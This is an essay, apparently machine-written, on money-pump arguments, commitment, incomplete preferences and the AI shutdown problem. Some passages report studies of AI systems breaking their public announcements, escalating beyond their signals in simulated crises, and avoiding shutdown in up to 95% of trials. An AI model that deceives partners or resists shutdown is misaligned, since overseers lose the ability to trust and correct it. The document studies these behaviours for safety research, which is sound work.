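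A good rule must therefore distinguish between a change in the facts and a foreseeable change in what the agent wants, and between a fact and someone's assertion of it. When the facts have changed, the agent should compare its options using the values it had when it made the plan. The returning dealer's offer is a surprise, but by those values the agent still does better to keep the $150. When the agent has only been told that the facts have changed, it should ask what the speaker gains. A dealer who earns $10 from a swap has an obvious reason to disparage the claim.

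An adversary could exploit such a rule by sending one false alarm after another, so that the agent pays for a check each time. If the agent has learned from earlier alarms to give the next one only a one-in-five chance of being true, a check is worth at most $6.

### What others do with a predictable agent

Keeping to plans also changes how others behave. Bratman notes that people will be more willing to make plans with you if they know you rarely reconsider a lunch appointment. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, showed that limiting your own options can give you an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds the usual condition that a commitment has value only if the other side believes it.

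But a partner who believes that the agent will never reconsider can also take advantage of it. Suppose the dealer pays the later claim and can reduce the payout after the agent has bought the claim, but must always honour a request to swap back. If the dealer knows that the agent never reconsiders, it can cut the payout from $150 to $60 or to nothing. If the agent will swap back whenever the payout falls below $90, the dealer gains nothing by cutting it below that, because the agent would pay the $10 fee and the dealer would have to hand over $100.

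An agent that keeps its word may also lose to one that doesn't. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier language models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, the models formed a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually written in its private plan that it would, and under the most deceptive conditions this happened in more than 90% of cases. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another.

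A good record can mislead others too. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude matched its actions to its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went beyond them 70% of the time. An opponent that based its forecasts on the early moves would have been badly wrong later. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, built up a reputation for passivity that made its threats less believable.

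Predictability is especially harmful when someone can make threats. Suppose an extortionist can destroy the agent's $150 claim at a cost of $5 and demands $40 to leave it alone. An agent that considers only what will happen from now on pays, because $110 is better than nothing. An extortionist who can predict this makes the threat, whereas one who knows that the agent never pays has no reason to spend the $5.

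Bratman's exception for obvious cases would help this extortionist, since paying $40 to save $150 is obviously worthwhile once the threat has been made. The test based on the agent's original values protects the agent better. At the outset, the agent would not have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays, because that would invite the threat.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about future consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten those they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. An experiment on threats therefore has to account for reputation separately. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) does this by labelling the scenarios in which others will see whether the agent gave in and adjust their later behaviour.

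According to Kokotajlo, such agents have a reason to commit themselves before others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Being first here means committing before you learn of the other driver's commitment, rather than earlier by the clock. If both drivers throw away their wheels without knowing that the other has done so, they crash.

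Agents under pressure to commit early also have to commit while they still know little. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different formulas for a fair bargain, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. He is not certain that this is a big problem. Some people object that costly threats are rare among humans, and he replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against.

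Easy solutions have not held up well. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

Transparency does not remove the danger either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at a cost. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make new threats possible and leave the agents worse off. An adversary with access to the model behind a language-model agent can test a threat many times before using it.

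### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz traces all the standard exploitation schemes to agents being disunified, meaning that they decide issues one by one. An exploiter who knows no more than the agent can't succeed against a unified agent that is competent at logic and mathematics and would rather be better off than worse off. Such an agent makes a single choice about the whole package of offers, so it would never choose a package that is certain to leave it worse off than refusing everything.

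The simplest case takes place at a single moment. Suppose you think that two horses each have a 30% chance of winning a race, but that the chance that either will win is only 50%. A bookmaker sells you a $100 bet on each horse for $30 and buys from you, for $50, a $100 bet that one of them will win. Each price looks fair to you. You have paid $60 and received $50, and you owe any winnings to the bookmaker, so you lose $10 whatever happens. If you had considered the three bets together, you would have seen this and refused at least one of them, even without correcting your probabilities.

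Unifying decisions over time is harder, because you have to settle all your present and future choices at once and may not have the self-control to carry them out. Rabinowicz regards resolute choice as a more limited and perhaps more realistic version, because a resolute agent could deviate from its plan but doesn't. He concludes that money pumps support only the conditional advice that if you want to be able to decide things separately, you should have preferences and beliefs that make it safe to do so.

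The philosopher Isaac Levi disagrees. He argues that an agent that cannot control its later choices never had the option of refusing everything, so its loss is more like a tax on its preferences than a sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz replies by imagining an agent that could decide on the whole series of offers at once but doesn't. Levi answers that it is always irrational to ignore available options. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because everyone ignores countless more detailed options in almost every decision.

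Rabinowicz's condition also applies to AI systems that divide their work between sessions, copies or subagents without a shared memory, though he does not write about AI. Suppose the two-payment agent is resolute and buys the $150 in one session, planning to keep it. If the next session has no record of the plan, the agent has only a $150 claim and an offer of earlier money to consider, and it swaps back, however resolute its developer has made it.

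Copies can be exploited even if each has flawless preferences. Suppose a company runs two copies of its purchasing agent. One has read a favourable report about a supplier and values a voucher from it at $60. The other has read an unfavourable report and values the voucher at $40. A dealer buys the voucher from the second copy for $45 and sells it to the first for $55. The company has its voucher back but is $10 poorer, though both copies traded reasonably given what they knew. Unlike either copy, the dealer knew both valuations, but it didn't need any information about the supplier beyond what the company already had on file.

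A divided agent can also miss a certain gain. Rabinowicz discusses a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, one on heads and one on tails in the same coin toss. Each costs $10 and pays $25 if it wins, so taking both brings a sure profit of $5. An agent might think the chance of heads could be anything from 20% to 80% and judge each option by its worst-case expected value. Such an agent refuses either bet alone, because the bet's expected value could be as low as 0.2 × $25 − $10 = −$5.

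Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that an agent with foresight takes both bets if they come one after the other, because once it has taken the first, it will see that the second guarantees a profit. Rabinowicz adds that the agent would still refuse both if they came together and it considered each separately. An agent running in two sessions with no shared record is in much the same position. In the second session it refuses because it doesn't know about the first bet, and in the first session it refuses because it can predict that refusal.

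A dealer who keeps making offers gains most when the agent forgets the ones it has refused. If a fresh session has a 10% chance of accepting a bad offer and each session decides independently, the chance that at least one of 20 sessions accepts is about 88%. A shared record of refused offers would help, as would a single component that must approve every trade. But an adversary who plants a false entry in the shared record would mislead every session at once.

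### What expected utility does not protect against

An agent that satisfies all four axioms can still lose everything it has. Suppose it cares only about expected dollars, and a dealer offers to release a payment of $150 for a $10 fee. The agent is 90% confident that the dealer is honest. It believes that after each fee, an honest dealer releases the $150 with probability one half and otherwise asks for another fee, while a fraudulent dealer always asks for another fee.

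This dealer is a fraud. Each new request halves the odds that the dealer is honest, which start at 9 to 1 and fall to 4.5 to 1, then 2.25 to 1, and so on. The agent updates its beliefs correctly and ignores the fees it has already paid. Another $10 is worth paying as long as $75 times the probability that the dealer is honest is more than $10. The agent therefore pays six times, losing $60, and refuses the seventh request.

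If the dealer can also fake evidence, the agent may never stop paying. Suppose the dealer sends a forged reference before each new request, and the agent considers the reference twice as likely to come from an honest dealer as from a fraud. This cancels the effect of the request, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the agent pays until its money runs out. Considering all the offers together would not help, because the agent would believe the whole series was a good investment. A spending limit of $30 would stop the agent after the third fee, whatever it believed.

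The money-pump arguments concern only losses that the agent could have foreseen as certain, so nothing here contradicts them. Rabinowicz notes that if an agent's betting rates obey the laws of probability, no set of bets offered all at once can guarantee it a loss. To be safe from a guaranteed loss on bets spread over time, the agent must also update its beliefs in the standard way and satisfy a principle called Reflection. Roughly, Reflection requires the agent's current probability for a claim to be 50% on the supposition that it will later think the claim is 50% likely.

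The person who expected a brainwashing violated Reflection for good reason. An AI agent is in the same position if it suspects that someone may tamper with its memory or its sources of information. If it satisfies Reflection anyway, it has to treat beliefs that an adversary may have planted as reliable. If it violates Reflection and decides on each bet separately, the persistent bookmaker can exploit it.

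## Agents that leave some options unranked

Nearly all the agents discussed so far can rank any two options they face, even if their rankings are circular or change over time. Other agents violate completeness because they have preferential gaps, which are pairs of options that they neither rank nor regard as equally good.

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to keep both costs and carbon emissions down, but says only that avoiding a tonne of carbon is worth between $40 and $60. The agent prefers one order to another only if that order is better at every rate in this range. Order A costs $1,000 and causes 2 tonnes of emissions, while order B costs $900 and causes 4. A costs $100 more, and the 2 tonnes it avoids are worth $80 at the lowest rate and $120 at the highest. B is $20 better at the lowest rate and A is $20 better at the highest, so the agent prefers neither.

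This lack of preference differs from indifference because it can persist when one option improves slightly. An agent with a fixed rate of $50 is indifferent between A and B, so a $5 discount on A would make it choose A. The agent with the range still has no preference after the discount, because at $40 a tonne B remains $15 better. Let A+ be order A with a $5 discount and A− be order A with a $5 surcharge. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but does not rank any of the three against B. It would prefer the discounted order to B only if the discount were more than $20.

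Gustafsson builds this insensitivity into his account of preferential gaps. He argues that if every small souring closed the gap, it would make no practical difference whether we called the agent indifferent. He also assumes that a gap which survives a souring of one option survives some souring of the other. An agent doesn't have a gap just because it hasn't thought about a pair yet. Gustafsson thinks preferences can work like a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but has a procedure for working out any sum you enter. The purchasing agent has a gap because its procedure leaves A and B unranked.

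The small-improvement test can suggest that preferences are incomplete when they aren't. Suppose the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar now cares only about taste, and still prefers three lumps to one. He is indifferent between one lump and two, and also between two and three, because he can't taste the difference. His preferences are complete but not transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. Choices alone may not show whether preferences are incomplete either. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro, 2025) shows that checking whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard.

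An agent that leaves some options unranked cannot be an expected utility maximiser. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

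### Swapping too readily and not readily enough

Suppose the purchasing agent has placed order A. A dealer offers to exchange it for B at no charge, and then to exchange B for A−. An agent that accepts any swap unless it prefers what it already has will accept both, because it does not rank B against A or A−. It ends up with its original order and has paid $5.

The agent could instead swap only for something it strictly prefers. It would then keep A and lose nothing. But if the second offer were A+ instead of A−, it would miss a $5 gain, because it would never accept the B it needs to trade for A+.

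| The agent's rule | Result if the offers are B, then A− | Result if the offers are B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Swap unless what you have is better | A− | A+ |
| Swap only for something better | A | A |

The agent that trades more readily falls into a money pump in the first series. The cautious agent pays nobody, so the second series is not a money pump, but refusing is still a dominated plan. Looking ahead would not help the cautious agent if it kept the same rule, because it would foresee refusing A+ once it had B.

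A committee would naturally follow the cautious rule. Wentworth has modelled agents with incomplete preferences as groups of subagents, each with a complete ranking, that trade only when no member objects. In our example, one subagent could value a tonne of carbon at $40 and the other at $60. The second would veto the swap from A to B, and the first would veto the swap from B to A+. Yet each would be $5 better off if they agreed to make both swaps together.

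### A money pump for completeness

The dealer who offers B and then A− is not guaranteed a profit. The agent may accept the first swap and refuse the second, leaving the dealer with A in exchange for B. Gustafsson calls such a scheme non-forcing, since the agent's preferences allow the loss but do not require it. He considers it implausible as a way to exploit anyone, but uses it to argue for a principle that makes a forcing pump possible.

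Gustafsson starts from the claim that accepting both swaps is irrational, because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. He argues that if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because A is no longer available by then and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. So it must be the first. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will do afterwards. Accepting B is therefore irrational even for an agent that would later refuse A−.

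The resulting precaution principle forbids an agent to give up an option for a choice between a soured version of that option and a third option, unless the agent prefers the third option to the soured version. If the purchasing agent follows this principle, it keeps A and avoids the first pump. But the dealer can then exploit this caution with four offers, where A−− is order A with a $10 surcharge and B− is order B with a $5 surcharge.

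| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with A− | offer 2 follows |
| 2 | ends with A−− | offer 3 follows |
| 3 | ends with B | offer 4 follows |
| 4 | ends with B− | keeps A |

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either A or B−. Refusing B at the third offer could therefore leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. So a cautious agent would take B. At the second offer, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A−. So the agent takes A− and pays $5, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds that, as with cyclic preferences, more offers could make the price very large.

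Rabinowicz disputes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. His counterexample, which Gustafsson discusses, is an agent torn between two complete rankings. In the carbon example, the ranking at $40 a tonne favours swapping A for B, and the ranking at $60 favours swapping B for A−. Neither ranking favours both swaps, so only the pair seems irrational. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the series cannot guide the agent away from completing it unless the rule prohibits something at a particular moment.

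A harder case for Gustafsson is an agent that knows how it will break ties. Suppose the purchasing agent is programmed to keep the current order whenever it has no preference. It can then predict that it would refuse offers 2, 3 and 4 and finish with A. Under the precaution principle, it should still pay $5 to avoid a mistake it knows it won't make. Gustafsson answers that his argument makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do, so the prediction does not undermine it. To block the argument, a critic would have to claim that the agent would be irrational to depart from its tie-breaking rule when the time came. That claim conflicts with separability, the assumption that only the options still open should matter.

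So the case for completeness depends heavily on separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this assumption and asks why an agent that knows someone is trying to exploit it can't take its earlier choices into account. The answer also affects Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence, because they assume completeness.

### Rules that look back

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that uses this kind of memory. The agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After exchanging A for B, it refuses A− because A− is worse than the A it gave up. The four-offer scheme also fails, because an agent that has refused A− will not take A−−, and one that has refused B will not take B−. The agent therefore ends with A or B and loses nothing. It can predict this at the first offer, so it needs no precautions.

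Thornley argues that the rule never requires such an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the decision tree and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. The agent would have foreseen this and would not have turned down X.

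As stated, the rule covers only options the agent has already turned down. It doesn't tell the agent to accept B in order to reach A+, because an agent that refuses the first swap and keeps A had not turned anything down before. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proposes a more general rule that covers this case by comparing whole plans. He distinguishes three properties:

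- An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a certain loss.
- An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain, even where its preferences would permit this.
- An agent is invulnerable if it is both.

Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so invulnerability is equivalent to opportunism. Petersen's "unexploitable" is a weak notion, because it covers an agent that may move from A to B to A− but doesn't have to. A lucky dealer could still take that agent's money.

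Petersen builds on a rule from Bradley (2015). *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only free of cycles that contain a strict preference. For example, an agent that likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z must not prefer Z to X. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first removes every option that is worse than some other option, then removes anything the agent regards as equal to one already removed. If an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and a third order C, but has not ranked C against A+, the rule removes A and then C.

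Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, first applies this test to the plans that are still available. Of the plans that pass, the agent may follow any that was not dominated by a better plan earlier. If an agent has A and will be offered B and then A+, keeping A is ruled out from the start, because accepting both swaps gives a strictly better result. If the offers are B and then A−, the agent may keep A, or swap it for B and stop there.

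He proves that a myopic agent using Bradley's rule can never be forced into a certain loss in a tree without chance events. An agent that plans ahead with Petersen's rule always ends with a result that was acceptable at the outset, even if it replans naively at every step. The proof extends to trees with chance events, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

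Sophisticated choice relies on backward induction, which doesn't determine what an agent will choose when it reaches two options it cannot rank. Rabinowicz suggested solving the tree once for each of those options and then choosing the best solution. Petersen shows that this method guarantees opportunism when combined with his own choice rule, but not with Bradley's. The result holds even if someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction first. The problem hardly arises for a resolute agent, because it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

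None of this refutes Gustafsson's view of what rationality requires, since Petersen's rule violates separability just as Thornley's does. An agent that starts with a choice between B and A− may take either, but one that gave up A to reach the same choice must take B. Still, Petersen's proofs show that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, which is more useful to someone designing a purchasing agent.

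### How much resoluteness and memory the rules require

Thornley's rule resembles resolute choice because it makes the agent's choice depend on options it can no longer reach. Following the rule requires real resoluteness only if the agent must act against its current preferences. The dean's candidate, who has given up contract A and now holds B, would have to refuse A− although they prefer it to B. An agent with preferential gaps and stable, transitive preferences never faces such a conflict in a tree it knows. It also refuses A−, but it does not prefer A− to B.

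Petersen's rule is weaker because it puts present preferences first and uses the past only to break ties. It would not stop the two-payment agent from swapping back, and neither would Rabinowicz's policy of following a plan unless one prefers to deviate.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule must remember which options it has turned down, but it doesn't need to remember a plan, as a resolute agent does. Its record can be shorter than a full history. If the agent has refused both A and A−, it can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. If it has also refused B, which it hasn't ranked against A, it must remember both A and B. An agent that leaves more options unranked may therefore have to remember more.

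The record has to reach every session, as a resolute agent's plan does. A session that holds B and has no record may take A− and pay the $5. Unexpected offers can also cause trouble, because the agent may find that everything now available is worse than something it refused, so Thornley's rule excludes every option. The agent still has to choose, and it may end up worse off than it could have been. Surprises can also hurt an agent with complete preferences.

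### Does the agent end up ranking everything?

Critics worry that an agent following such a rule will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. For example, after exchanging A for B, the agent reliably chooses B over A−, just as it would if it preferred B to A−.

The effect is larger over many choices. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that it will place two orders and can avoid 2 tonnes of carbon in each by paying an extra $110 in the first ($55 a tonne) and $90 in the second ($45 a tonne). Considered separately, both prices are within the range where the agent has no preference. But paying only in the first order would be a mistake, because paying only in the second would avoid the same 2 tonnes for $20 less. So if the agent pays the $110, it must also pay the $90.

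With a hundred such orders at prices spread between $40 and $60 a tonne, every undominated plan pays for the cheapest reductions up to some cut-off and refuses the rest. An observer could explain the agent's purchases by a fixed price of carbon. *Choosing how to choose* reaches a related conclusion about agents with a range of probabilities instead of a range of prices. If such agents have precise opinions about which decisions they will face, under certain further conditions they should coordinate how they settle unranked choices instead of picking at random each time.

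Petersen replies that we should distinguish between what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. The purchasing agent could have adopted any of many cut-offs at the outset. Its later purchases are predictable because it keeps to the one it chose, but this doesn't show that it had to choose that one. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we have not learned that it prefers hay.

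This reply is convincing about the agent's preferences, but the practical worry remains. A developer who wanted the agent to stay open to either option later would gain little from the fact that it was open to both before it started.

Petersen's reply assumes the agent knows which choices it may face. If it does not, trammelling in his sense can occur. Suppose the agent trades A for B, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers A−. A version of Petersen's rule that takes account of the past after a surprise forbids A−, so the agent must keep B, although it has no preference between B and A−. If the surprise only rearranges options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs.

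Petersen proves a limit on the effect when new options do appear. Suppose we can sort all the options into classes, so that the agent can rank any two in the same class but no two from different classes. Then its choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. These are, roughly, the best options in each class.

The limit doesn't cover the purchasing agent, because its options don't divide into such classes. It prefers order B with a $25 discount to both A and B, which would put all three in the same class, but it cannot rank A against B. The result applies to an agent that never compares options of different kinds, however much one of them improves, which is the sort of agent Thornley wants to build.

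### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's version of the problem, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 Thornley proved that this is hard to achieve if the agent has a preference between what it expects to happen with the button pressed and what it expects with the button unpressed. Given several assumptions, including backward induction, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to press it itself.

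Thornley proposes giving the agent no such preference. Under a condition called POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the agent can prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It may prefer ten coins to five if it will run for an hour either way, but it does not prefer an hour with ten coins to a minute with one. The agent needs a preferential gap between these options rather than indifference, because if it were indifferent, a single extra coin would give it a reason to interfere with the button. The money-pump argument for completeness matters here because a competent agent of this kind would be impossible if an agent could avoid certain losses only by ranking all its options.

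If such an agent can rank any two courses of events of the same length, each length forms one of Petersen's classes. With three possible shutdown times, the agent still has at least three options to choose among arbitrarily, however many surprises it meets. Petersen concludes that some of the gaps will remain, and that the question is whether the gaps disappear in a way that matters.

They might do so if the agent behaved like a committee. Suppose one subagent cares only about coins collected when the button is pressed, and another only about coins collected when it is not. In one task the agent gets 10 coins if someone presses the button and 1 if nobody does. In a second task the amounts are reversed. If the chance of a press is one half in each task, each subagent expects 5.5 of the coins it cares about across both tasks. Each would expect 10 if they agreed to press the button in the first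 task and prevent a press in the second. The agent would then interfere with the button both times without either subagent giving anything up.

POST alone does not rule out such a bargain. Thornley therefore adds a principle for risky choices, which roughly requires that the agent not mind when probability shifts from one shutdown time to another. Petersen's rule doesn't supply this principle. It shows that the agent can leave some options unranked without accepting sure losses, but it doesn't determine how the agent will treat the shutdown button.

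By 2026 researchers had trained simple agents along these lines. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who used a reward scheme called DReST to train agents that collect coins on a small grid. The agents could lengthen the game by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues scored them on two measures. If L is the length of the game, the first is

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l),

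which is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The second measure, Usefulness, divides the coins the agent is expected to collect in a game of each length by the most it could expect to collect in that time, then averages these fractions according to how often each length occurs. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

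Thorstad objects that the second measure misses a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one. An agent that always extends the game gets 10 coins, while a neutral agent gets 5.5 on average. Both have perfect Usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can in whichever game it plays. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Thorstad compares this reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. That argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

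The neutral agent has lost nothing by its own preferences, because it does not rank the long game above the short one. It is neither exploited nor following a dominated plan. The whole loss falls on its owner, who wanted the coins. That loss may be acceptable if the alternative is an agent that resists shutdown, but Thorstad doubts that the evidence for such resistance is strong enough.

He points out that Thornley's theorem doesn't account for what an agent might learn from being asked to stop. An agent that cares about human preferences could treat an urgent request as a sign that carrying on would be harmful, and so prefer to shut down. On this view, developers could give the agent a complete ranking that depends on whether anyone has asked it to stop. But this works only if the agent already has roughly the right concerns, and Thornley's proposal is intended for cases where developers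 cannot be sure of that.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown. In a separate test, explaining the reason for the shutdown had the same effect. Thorstad adds that continuing would not have done serious harm in any of the tasks in Schlatter's experiment.

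## Does the threat of exploitation make AI agents maximise expected utility?

Thornley's proposal for the off switch goes against an assumption common among AI safety researchers. They have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). If so, an agent with preferential gaps would tend to lose them as it became more capable. The usual reason for this assumption is that someone could money-pump any other kind of agent.

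Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the argument into steps much like these:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is exploitable.
2. Highly capable AI agents will not be exploitable.
3. Therefore, highly capable AI agents will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximise expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour. The agent doesn't have to store utilities or multiply them by probabilities, as long as it makes the same choices as an agent that does. Bales adds that the conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what such agents will do. He thinks it doesn't, and that both premises are false.

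### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's versions

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). Economists had derived expected utility from axioms that they thought a rational agent must accept. An AI system that developed in some complicated way might not accept them, so Omohundro argues instead that violating them creates vulnerabilities, which he defines as things that use up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, someone with circular preferences over three cities will waste time and energy driving between them, even if nobody is trying to exploit them.

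Omohundro thinks self-improving machines will remove more of these vulnerabilities than evolution does. He describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed this habit, but evolution corrects only mistakes that occur. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he says economic competition also acts only on flaws that competitors are already exploiting. A machine that can examine and change its own code could look for every possible vulnerability and remove it, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

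AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent that wastes nothing must act as if it had consistent values. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. If no such change could save more lives, his decisions fit a fixed price per life, such as $500,000, even if he has never thought of one. There are exceptions for options too large for his budget. Yudkowsky thinks many theorems of this kind support expected utility, and that no rival has similar support. He admits that his own examples are only intuitive arguments that such theorems should exist.

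Yudkowsky's claim about AI is more cautious. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he imagines an agent that spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where it started. Its programmers might notice and correct this, training might discourage it, or the agent might change its own behaviour. Nobody has to know about the axioms, because the wasted money is reason enough to fix the problem. He therefore expects strong optimisation to remove inconsistencies that are damaging and easy to find. He concludes that people should not be able to predict any large inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent, because any they could foresee would also have been easy for the agent to remove.

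Such an agent could still have less obvious inconsistencies. Suppose you ask it how likely a mathematical claim is to be true, then how likely it is that the claim and a lemma are both true. The second probability can't be higher than the first, but hearing the lemma may show the agent how to prove the claim, so its second answer may be higher. Yudkowsky also accepts that there could be a better decision theory that nobody has discovered, and he warns developers not to let safety depend on an agent becoming consistent.

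### The axiom without a money pump

Bales rejects the premise that violating any axiom makes an agent exploitable, because Gustafsson found only a close variant of a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but also prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it would rather have A minus a penny than B, it also prefers A minus a penny to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether 10% or one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it hasn't taken a certain loss, though the payment may seem excessive.

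A highly capable agent might behave this way. Bales imagines an AI system that promotes wellbeing and regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed amount to remove any chance of such suffering. Even so, a stranger could not easily get £100 from it by promising an infinite benefit, because the agent would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

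This gap in the argument may not matter much. Theorists have models of agents that violate continuity, and they could also assume continuity to keep a model manageable. Completeness is more controversial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's and Petersen's choice rules show that agents can leave options unranked without being exploitable. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he wants to predict what agents do, not how they decide. This is plausible for the purchasing agent whose orders all fit one price of carbon, but less plausible for Thornley's neutral agent, which still chooses the short and long games equally often after someone adds a coin to one of them. An expected utility maximiser that prefers more coins to fewer would not do that.

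### Possible exploiters and actual losses

There is some reason to expect capable agents to avoid exploitation. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, abandon the weaker ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes an agent less competent, this work should make exploitation less likely. Bales accepts this but doubts that this work will make agents completely immune to exploitation.

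Company boards, for example, face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Even if each director has transitive preferences, the board's preferences can form a cycle, for the same reason the purchasing agent's did when it compared suppliers on three criteria. Presumably boards keep majority voting because exploitation is rare or because voting has other benefits.

Greater intelligence could make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. An agent that notices more differences between options can have more detailed preferences, which can conflict in more ways.

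An agent loses nothing by being exploitable in a situation that never arises. To exploit it deliberately, someone must know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the right offers. If the agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. An agent can also lose without an exploiter, as Omohundro's driver does, but only if the right options come up in the right order.

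Suppose the purchasing agent loses $60 each time it goes round its circle of suppliers, and does so by chance twice a year. Its owner loses $120 a year, so a $5,000 repair would hardly be worthwhile. If a supplier discovered the pattern and arranged one circuit a day, the loss would be $21,900 a year, and the repair would pay for itself in less than three months. But the owner could instead allow only one paid switch a month, which would limit the fees to $240 a year without changing the agent's preferences.

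An AI agent's past losses may be a poor guide to its future ones. If many companies use copies of the same agent, a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, so looking for flaws becomes more profitable. Bales notes that an adversary might get access to an AI system's source code, which could make some forms of exploitation more likely than they are among humans.

An adversary who can't find an inconsistency in an agent's preferences can still exploit it in other ways, as the fraudulent dealer did. Bales points out that people usually take advantage of others through force, economic power, false information or superior knowledge. Developers could also use the time they spend removing cycles from the agent's preferences to teach it to recognise fraud instead, which might save more money.

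### Repairing one loop at a time

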